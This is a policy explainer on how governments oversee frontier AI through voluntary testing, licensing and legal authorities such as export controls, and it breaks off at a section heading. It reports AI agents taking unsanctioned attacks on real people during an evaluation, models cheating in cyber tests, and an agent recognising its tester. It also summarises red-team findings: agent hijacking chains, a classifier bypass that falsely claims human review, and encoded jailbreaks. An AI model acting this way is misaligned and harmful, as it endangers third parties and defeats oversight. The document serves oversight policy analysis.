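# Voluntary Testing or Binding Licensing: How Governments Can Oversee Frontier AI

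## What voluntary testing and licensing are, and what oversight must achieve

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments can oversee such models through voluntary testing or licensing. Under voluntary testing, the company that trains a model (its developer) lets a government body examine it, usually before release, though no law requires this. Under licensing, the law forbids the developer to train, use or release the model until an authority has given permission. Intermediate options include requiring developers to publish safety information, making tests compulsory, and giving authorities the power to stop a particular release.

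The United States relies on voluntary testing. As of December 2026, no federal law there requires a licence for an AI model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), bills that would bind frontier developers have support in both parties, but the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain because different parties control Congress and the White House.

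### Why governments want to see a model before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early policy definition of frontier AI. The white paper's 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It applies the term to highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. Nobody knows what a new model can do until someone tests it, so the definition has to cover models that could be dangerous before anyone has shown that they are.

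The same white paper gives three reasons for government involvement. Dangerous capabilities can appear without the developer predicting or noticing them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer struggles to keep people from misusing it. Models also spread quickly through theft or open release, so safeguards on the original no longer help. Dangers therefore tend to be discovered late and mistakes are hard to undo, which is the case for checking for them early. But the white paper also warns against overregulation that stifles innovation, and a test can miss the capability it was meant to find.

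In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this severe. That judgement is now dated. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* described OpenAI and Anthropic as both dealing, by the autumn of 2026, with uncomfortable demonstrations of what their models could do with cyber tools.

The white paper describes its definition as too imprecise for a regulation, so lawmakers have had to find something they can measure. The first candidate was the computing power used in training. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, the basis for a draft bill the company has shared with members of Congress, adds a financial threshold. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue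 exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models are covered. A model can therefore count as "frontier" under one scheme but not another.

### What each kind of document binds

A court can enforce a contract, but the contract doesn't bind a developer that never signed it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests models, uses a type of contract called a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, lists a CRADA with the non-profit OpenMined.

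A memorandum of understanding usually records what two bodies intend to do and gives neither a remedy if the other stops. CAISI has one with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, on evaluating AI during procurement. A memorandum can still contain binding promises, so anyone judging an agreement has to read its terms, not just its title, to see what each side must do and what happens if it fails.

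An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds officials and reaches private companies only where the president already has legal power over them. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to design a framework through which developers can offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order gives nobody a right to sue. It also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as their authority for a licence, but they could still rely on another law that gave them the authority. The consultancy EY thought that compulsory preclearance would probably need legislation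 from Congress, except in the government's own purchasing.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree, and can impose fines or criminal penalties. A regulation, in American usage, is a rule that an agency writes under authority granted by a statute. It has the force of law, but a court can strike it down if it exceeds that authority. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, is instead legislation itself and applies directly in every member state.

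### The tools, from pledge to licence

Governments have six main tools. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest in legal force.

| Tool | What the developer must do | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Nothing that a court would enforce; the developer makes a public promise | Release goes ahead |
| Voluntary testing agreement | Nothing unless it signs; after that, whatever the agreement makes binding | Release goes ahead |
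| Disclosure duty | Report or publish stated facts, such as safety plans, test results and incidents | Release goes ahead |
| Mandatory testing | Submit the model for evaluation, in some versions with a fixed wait | Release goes ahead, at once or when the wait ends |
| Power to block | Obey an order to stop, from an agency or a court | Release goes ahead |
| Licence | Obtain permission before training, use or release | Release stays unlawful |

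A rule's legal force can differ from its practical effect. In Anthropic's draft, the power to block applies only to a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. A power that narrow might go unused for years, while a plain duty to submit every model for testing would affect every release. A voluntary arrangement can also become a de facto licence if developers wait for government consent that no statute requires, and critics say this has happened in the United States. Real schemes also combine tools. Anthropic's draft combines its power to block with disclosure duties and regular review by outside evaluators.

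The most important difference, shown in the last column of the table, is what happens if the government does nothing. Under a licence, the developer has to produce evidence and cannot release the model until the regulator approves it. Under every weaker tool, the developer can release the model unless the government notices a problem, gathers evidence and acts before the release date.

American drug law shows why this default matters. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes what it calls approval regulation of frontier AI, describes how that law developed. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill shipped a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poisonous compound used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it gave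 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse. The law resembled a licence, but a drug was still approved by default if the FDA did not act in time. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

An AI bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 uses the same construction. Developers would have to submit models for government review but could deploy a model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The clause on missed deadlines is the first one worth checking when comparing bills.

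The default also determines who is harmed when a reviewer is slow or underfunded. If release requires the reviewer's approval, a safe model sits idle and its developer loses money, whereas if release can go ahead unless the reviewer objects, the public gets a model that nobody outside the company has examined. This matters in practice because CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

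### Six functions of oversight

Oversight can be divided into six functions: notice, access, standard, hold, recall and coverage. These help show what a government can do on the day a developer finishes a dangerous model, which is hard to tell from the names of the tools.

*Notice* means that the government learns that a model exists and what it can do. Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and reporting requirements for this purpose. The difficulty is timing, because a developer may use a model internally for months before release. If the government learns of the model only when its release is announced, it is too late to oversee that internal use. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, first among the challenges to its own scheme.

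With *access*, government testers can examine the model in depth instead of reading the developer's account of it. Massengill tested its elixir, but nobody tested it for toxicity until an outside laboratory did so after the first deaths. A developer's safety report has the same weakness, because it covers only the dangers the developer thought to look for. The testing agreement should set the depth and terms of access.

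A *standard* is a stated threshold for judging test results. For example, ABC News described how the US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. Without a threshold, an AI evaluation produces a measurement but doesn't establish whether the model passes. The June 2026 order provides for a threshold to determine which models count as "covered frontier models" and so may enter the voluntary process, but that threshold doesn't determine which of them are safe enough to leave it.

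*Holding* a model means delaying or stopping its release. A hold may last a fixed number of days while testers finish their work, or until the developer fixes a fault. Holds matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to run, because the copies cannot be recalled after release.

*Recall* is the power to make a developer change or withdraw a model after release. Even a good early test does not remove the need for this power. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that new techniques can improve a model after deployment, and they wanted developers to repeat the risk assessment when significant new information appears. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the elixir, and they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers faster than that, but it cannot collect the copies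 of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

*Coverage* is how far the scheme reaches developers who would rather not take part. Voluntary testing does worst here, because the least careful company has the most reason to stay away and a foreign company may have no reason to join. Governments can sometimes test a model even if its developer refuses. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model that anyone can download and test. But this gives governments only access to the model, and only after its release.

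Penalties make each of these functions dependable. Without a fine, a duty to notify is in effect a request, and an order to hold a release deters little if defying it costs the developer less than the delay would. The penalty must also fit the function, since a fine may get a developer to file a late report but cannot undo a release. A scheme without penalties may still work, but it depends on the developer's goodwill, reputation, or hope of some benefit from the government, any of which can change between one model and the next.

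### From licensing proposals to safety institutes

Licensing had prominent supporters in the US Senate in spring 2023. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported that Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, called for a licensing regime in April. At a hearing on 16 May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away" (PBS, 2023). Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that Altman's proposal was not ready. On 7 September Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for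 legislation, which Congress did not enact. Its principles included a licensing regime and transparency requirements for companies in high-risk AI development, according to Blumenthal's summary in a Tech Policy Press transcript.

Governments turned instead to company promises and testing bodies. Under President Joe Biden, leading companies pledged to develop their models safely and to share details with the government. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, the United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a government taskforce. The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute within NIST the same month. Other countries followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link these bodies in a network. The British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, to mark a focus on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks.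 The American one became CAISI that June and stayed within NIST, as MacKenzie noted in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In October 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Donald Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It says it still works through voluntary agreements and concentrates its evaluations on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. UK AISI also tests models before release through access agreements with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

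## How to run a voluntary testing agreement

In a voluntary evaluation, the government chooses the tests and the developer decides nearly everything else: whether to sign, what to hand over and when, what to fix, and when to release. By early 2024, Britain had begun testing models before release, and the United States signed its first agreements that August.

### Signing the agreement

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each sets up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Neither is legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The parties later renegotiated the memoranda to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and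 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson described the partnerships as ongoing under the updated memoranda (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total seems to include evaluations done after release as well as before, and NIST does not list them, so readers can't tell from it how often CAISI sees a model early enough to affect its release.

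In Britain, AI companies promised access to their models before they signed formal agreements. Ahead of the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to giving UK AISI their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024, FedScoop reported. According to the list of posts on AISI's website, the institute signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as CAISI did.

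NIST's two announcements mention no minimum number of days for testing and no duty to wait for the results. The phrase "major new models" is also open to argument, and the developer is the first to know what it is training. UK AISI looks for systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide, but concedes that this could miss others that pose a risk. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), which includes that concession, suggests testing again when a developer connects a released model to new tools, trains it for a specialised field or lets it handle much longer inputs. An agreement should list such triggers, because otherwise the developer can treat a large change as a routine update.

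### Keeping secrets on both sides

A testing agreement needs to protect both the developer's unreleased product and the testers' sensitive material on how to get dangerous help out of a model. UK AISI restricts each group's information to a named list of staff. It also gives each main company and each pre-release exercise its own code name, so that people outside the testing team cannot tell from the team's messages whose model it is testing. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments.

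The developer decides whether to promise not to record what the testers type (a non-logging guarantee). Without that promise, a company could train its next model on the test questions, which would make a good result less informative. The government decides how much of its method to reveal. UK AISI keeps the details confidential to prevent manipulation, according to the British technology trade association techUK (2024). But a developer needs some detail to fix a fault, and in 2024 UK AISI was still working out how much to share.

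An agreement also needs terms for accidents on the government's side, including who must tell whom, how quickly, and who bears the cost. UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents it was running took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It changed the security of its evaluations and then investigated why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on.

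### What the testers receive, and when

The developer also decides which version of the model to provide. UK AISI asks for the version that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It wants to switch the safeguards around the model on and off, and to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). It also asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's staff and the results of the developer's own evaluations.

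Testing the helpful-only version matters because refusals hide what a model can do. If an attacker gets past them, the public is exposed to capabilities that a test of the finished product may never have measured. NIST writes that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't.

Time is the other constraint. UK AISI has piloted three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they suggest a worrying jump in capability, staff spend another one to two weeks probing the model by hand. The deepest tier is expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model or try to extract dangerous help from it. This can take several more weeks. The June 2026 executive order sets a window of up to 30 days, which would leave almost no time for the third tier if the first two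 took their full four weeks.

The developer sets the release date, and therefore the testers' deadline. So UK AISI designs, reviews and approves its experiments, and drafts its report, before it receives the model. During the test, staff only have to adapt the prompts and tools, run the experiments and fill in the results. UK AISI has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, though in 2024 it did not know how to define a close enough resemblance.

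### Choosing tests and reading the scores

UK AISI chose to focus on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. In its cheapest method, the model answers a set of questions and another language model grades the answers using expert-written rubrics. To test cyber skills, it often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a target computer and find hidden text. Red-teaming covers fewer topics in more depth. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the AI and with existing tools such as internet search. UK AISI advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

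A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers did not find the prompts, tools or extra training that would bring it out. UK AISI said in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. To avoid overestimating a model's ability, it tunes its methods on one set of tasks and scores the model on another.

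High scores need checking as well. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read the record of what a model did before they credit it with a skill. In April 2026 an agent inside one of UK AISI's closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. A model that can tell who is testing it might behave differently during the test. The developer could help with the setup, which could make it easier to find and remove clues to the tester's identity.

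### From finding to fix

Once the testers report a fault, the developer decides what to do about it. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, but it red-teamed the released product. It found two new security flaws, and its staff at first thought that attackers could not exploit either one because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which takes over the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time.

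A sophisticated attacker could have used the flaws CAISI found in OpenAI's agent to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The finding led OpenAI to change the product's safeguards, but it came too late to affect the release.

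UK AISI started earlier, in May 2025, and worked on a different problem. It attacked the safeguards that stop OpenAI's systems from helping with biological misuse, and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and its internal policy guidance. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for misuse, and switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The teams met about once a week. After UK AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and UK AISI probed it again.

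UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in this way. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training of its classifiers (models that sort harmful from harmless content). Tests of the complete product also exposed settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many harmful requests), but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker. The collaboration changed the safeguards substantially, and OpenAI's account mentions no delay to either launch.

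Anthropic went further and redesigned a safeguard. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed the content could get it past the classifiers, and Anthropic patched that vulnerability. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company restructured the safeguard in response, to address the whole class of weakness.

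These accounts come mainly from the companies. NIST (2025) and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both endorsed the work but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The developers chose which findings to describe, so a fault they declined to fix would be unlikely to appear. The cases are good evidence that government testers can find serious faults and that developers will sometimes fix them quickly, but they can't show how often that happens.

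### The cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI published its own test results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In the capture-the-flag tests, each model attempted each task five times and could use up to 50 million tokens (units of text that a model processes) per attempt on the harder levels. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

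Those tasks test single skills, whereas a real attack chains many steps together. UK AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a corporate network for practising attacks. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

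With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level. The conditions also helped the model. UK AISI gave it network access and told it to attack, nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so the test did not show how well it could attack industrial equipment.

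A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but The Decoder noted that no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Testing only the April version would have understated the capabilities of what customers could later use under the same name.

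The April result doesn't appear to have changed Anthropic's release decision. When the company announced the model, it already thought it too dangerous for general release and had started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. UK AISI's work mattered because it gave outsiders a reason to believe Anthropic's claims, which sceptics suspected were exaggerated. The sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5, which became the second model to finish one of the institute's ranges. Anthropic restricted its model while OpenAI launched one with similar scores on many tests, and no government had set a threshold for judging which company was right.

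### What the public learns

The government decides what to publish, within the limits set by the agreement and the secrecy of the material. UK AISI does not release all its results, since they often contain sensitive material, and it stresses that its tests are not "government safety certificates". It has published some joint pre-release evaluations with its American counterpart, including those of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. It also publishes trends across models. AISI found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour, and that by 2025 they completed more than 40%. AISI can use aggregate figures like these to warn the public about where the technology is heading without exposing one company's weaknesses, but they give customers little help in judging a particular model on sale.

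CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, the Associated Press reported. The White House has not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised that month, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted. An agreement could prevent part of this secrecy by requiring a short public notice for every test. The notice would give the model's name, the dates of access, the version tested, the subjects covered and whether the developer fixed what the testers found, none of which would give an attacker instructions.

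### Why collaborate, and what goes wrong

The best argument for voluntary testing is that a willing developer can give testers deep access. A law can compel a company to hand over a model, but it could not easily compel the company's engineers to suggest where the weak points might be. Anthropic gave testers a list of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers, and its staff were in daily contact with them during critical phases. OpenAI says such access revealed failures that real attackers would have found much harder to discover. It is uncertain whether developers would become less candid under a legal duty, since a company that has to pass a test also has reasons to help the tester understand its product.

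Governments bring knowledge that companies lack, and Anthropic names cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling as examples. Specialists from across the US government can join CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. They can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, which private testers usually cannot do.

Testing methods can also change quickly under a voluntary agreement. Within about a month of the first complete run of The Last Ones, a model had finished both of UK AISI's ranges. The institute had already said that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and it planned new ones with active monitoring and defences. If a statute had fixed the old ranges as the official test, the legislature or an agency would have had to amend it almost at once. A statute could avoid this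 by leaving the choice of tests to an agency.

The weaknesses come from the same dependence on goodwill. Testing can happen late, as when CAISI's red-teamers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent after customers already had it. Google and Microsoft promised Britain pre-release access in 2023 but reached agreements with CAISI only in May 2026, about 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic. Access can also be partial. UK AISI asks to be able to fine-tune models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions fine-tuning in its 2025 list of the access it provided. The projects those lists cover mostly tested safeguards, for which fine-tuning matters less, so the omission may be harmless.

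Outright refusals are harder to document. UK AISI has published the access it needs without naming any company that withheld it, and NIST's two announcements name only developers that agreed. A developer that refuses breaks no law, and the government may keep quiet so that it can ask again. The public record may therefore overstate how much developers cooperate. A yearly table of requests, with the date and extent of the access each developer granted, would correct this.

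Even a full and timely test gives the government no say over release. UK AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI had begun rolling out the model on 3 September, according to the news agency AFP. UK AISI may have told OpenAI much sooner, but the finding was not yet public when the first customers had to decide whether to use the model. The UK government says its institute's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". In the cases described here, the findings led companies to change safeguards, but none is known to have delayed a launch.

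### Scores on the six functions

| Function | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Partial | Developers that sign show the institutes major new models, including some unreleased ones. NIST's announcements mention no duty to report internal use. |
| Access | Strong, while the developer cooperates | Testers have received helpful-only models, safeguard prototypes and internal documents. The developer can narrow or end this access. |
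| Standard | Weak | UK AISI began work on capability thresholds in 2024, but no agreed result counts as a fail. |
| Hold | None | The developer can release the model before the tests end or despite what they find. |
| Recall | None as a power | Developers have fixed faults after release, once within a business day, but by choice. |
| Coverage | Weak | The agreements reach only developers that sign. Governments can test open-weight models without consent, as CAISI and UK AISI could with China's Kimi K3, but only after release. |

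Better drafting could raise some of these scores without a new law. An agreement could require notice when a developer starts to use a new model internally, set a minimum testing period and state in advance which results would require stronger safeguards. A developer could even sign a binding contract to wait for the results. But a government needs legal authority to oversee a company that refuses to sign.

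## How to find legal authority to demand, delay or withdraw a model

Congress has passed no law specifically for examining or stopping a model against its developer's wishes, so American officials must rely on older laws on research, defence production, exports and government purchasing. Most of these give officials, at most, notice of a model or access to it. Officials have so far used only export-control law to take a frontier model off the market, and lawyers disagree about whether it gives them that power.

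### Executive orders

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on why an executive order alone cannot bind a private company. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not, because neither the Constitution nor an Act of Congress gave him the power. An order telling OpenAI to hold a model for 60 days would probably fail for the same reason.

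Executive Order 14409 stays within that limit. It directs the National Security Agency to run the classified benchmarks, but for developers the order is "voluntary in form" (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

Orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The next president could also revoke Order 14409.

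### Research agreements

NIST's founding statute lets it sign contracts, including cooperative research arrangements, for its own purposes. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 sets the terms for CRADAs, the research contracts that CAISI uses. Neither law allows NIST to demand a model, so CAISI gets only what a developer agrees to give.

In return, the 1986 Act offers developers confidentiality and resources. An agency may not disclose trade secrets it obtains from its partner under a CRADA, and may keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years. It may also contribute staff, equipment and laboratories, but no money. A company that signs only a memorandum has less specific protection, though a separate criminal statute forbids federal employees to leak trade secrets.

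If a developer broke a CRADA, the government could in principle sue for breach of contract. It would have to show what it had lost, which is hard when the loss is a missed chance to run tests, and a court might not order the company to hand over the model. The non-binding memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 don't offer even that remedy. If a company told its customers that the government tests its models and then stopped sharing them with the government, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the claim as a deceptive practice. But such a case would be novel, and it would punish the false claim without getting anyone access to the model.

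### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to keep the armed forces supplied. Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the Act or study the industrial base. Wilfully refusing is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but the prospect of prison might deter its executives from refusing.

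Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, covering their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. The order gave the government notice during training, which no voluntary agreement guarantees, but it did not let the government run its own tests or delay a release.

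The objection to this use is that Congress wanted to secure supplies for defence, and regular safety reports on a commercial product have little to do with that. The reply is that the armed forces now buy frontier models, so studying the companies that make them is studying the industrial base. This seems good enough to support a reporting duty, especially one that concentrates on military and cyber capabilities. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

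Title I of the Act goes further and lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other contracts. The government might use it to demand access to a model for defence work, but it is a poor basis for keeping a model from the public. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met, and it is hard to call a model scarce when its developer can serve it to many customers at once.

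Using the Act may also contradict the government's other claims about a company. The possibility of applying it to Anthropic came up during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A federal judge observed in the *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) that this would make Anthropic essential to national security, when the Pentagon was calling it a threat. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so anyone planning to use it should also check that it is in force.

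### Export controls: can they reach a hosted model?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. BIS can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately.

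Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026, covering access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere, and the company switched both models off for everyone. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but never this broadly.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is section 4817 of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported cyber capabilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent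 for using that ground to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

Whether export control law reaches a model depends on what the government controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates the weights, the outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect a developer's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix the model. BIS also removed the Biden administration's entry for weights from the control list in November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026).

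The case for controlling a model's outputs is stronger than it first appears. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A model's instructions for building a cyber weapon could meet that definition, and the user clearly receives them. But the June letter named the two models and no particular outputs, and according to Mayer Brown it did not identify the controlled items that the models were necessary for. Most of a model's outputs have nothing to do with controlled items, so a ban on all use would also require proof that the developer's filters could not block the dangerous outputs.

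The government's remaining argument, which rests on access, has the weakest support in the text of the rules. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, say that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

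The government's best counterargument relies on distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. If distillation carries a model's abilities abroad, selling access looks more like sending the technology. But people can also laboriously extract technology from object code, and BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

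BIS moved towards controlling remote access in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese and certain other companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for the whole rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to remote access but has not become law. Even if the rule survives, it helps little with hosted models, because it applies to exported chips, and a model running on servers in Virginia may involve none.

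Sanctions law seems to be no better a source of authority. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers some foreign transactions that export law does not, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", and according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, a model and its outputs arguably qualify.

The export regulations exempt software that a company has already published, so they do not cover copies of open-weight models already in circulation. Officials might still act before publication. The State Department once told the company Defense Distributed that posting computer design files online was an export, because foreigners could download them (*State of Washington v. United States Department of State*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2019). That theory came from arms-export law,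 and applying it to open weights would invite a free-speech challenge.

### What a court could do about an export order

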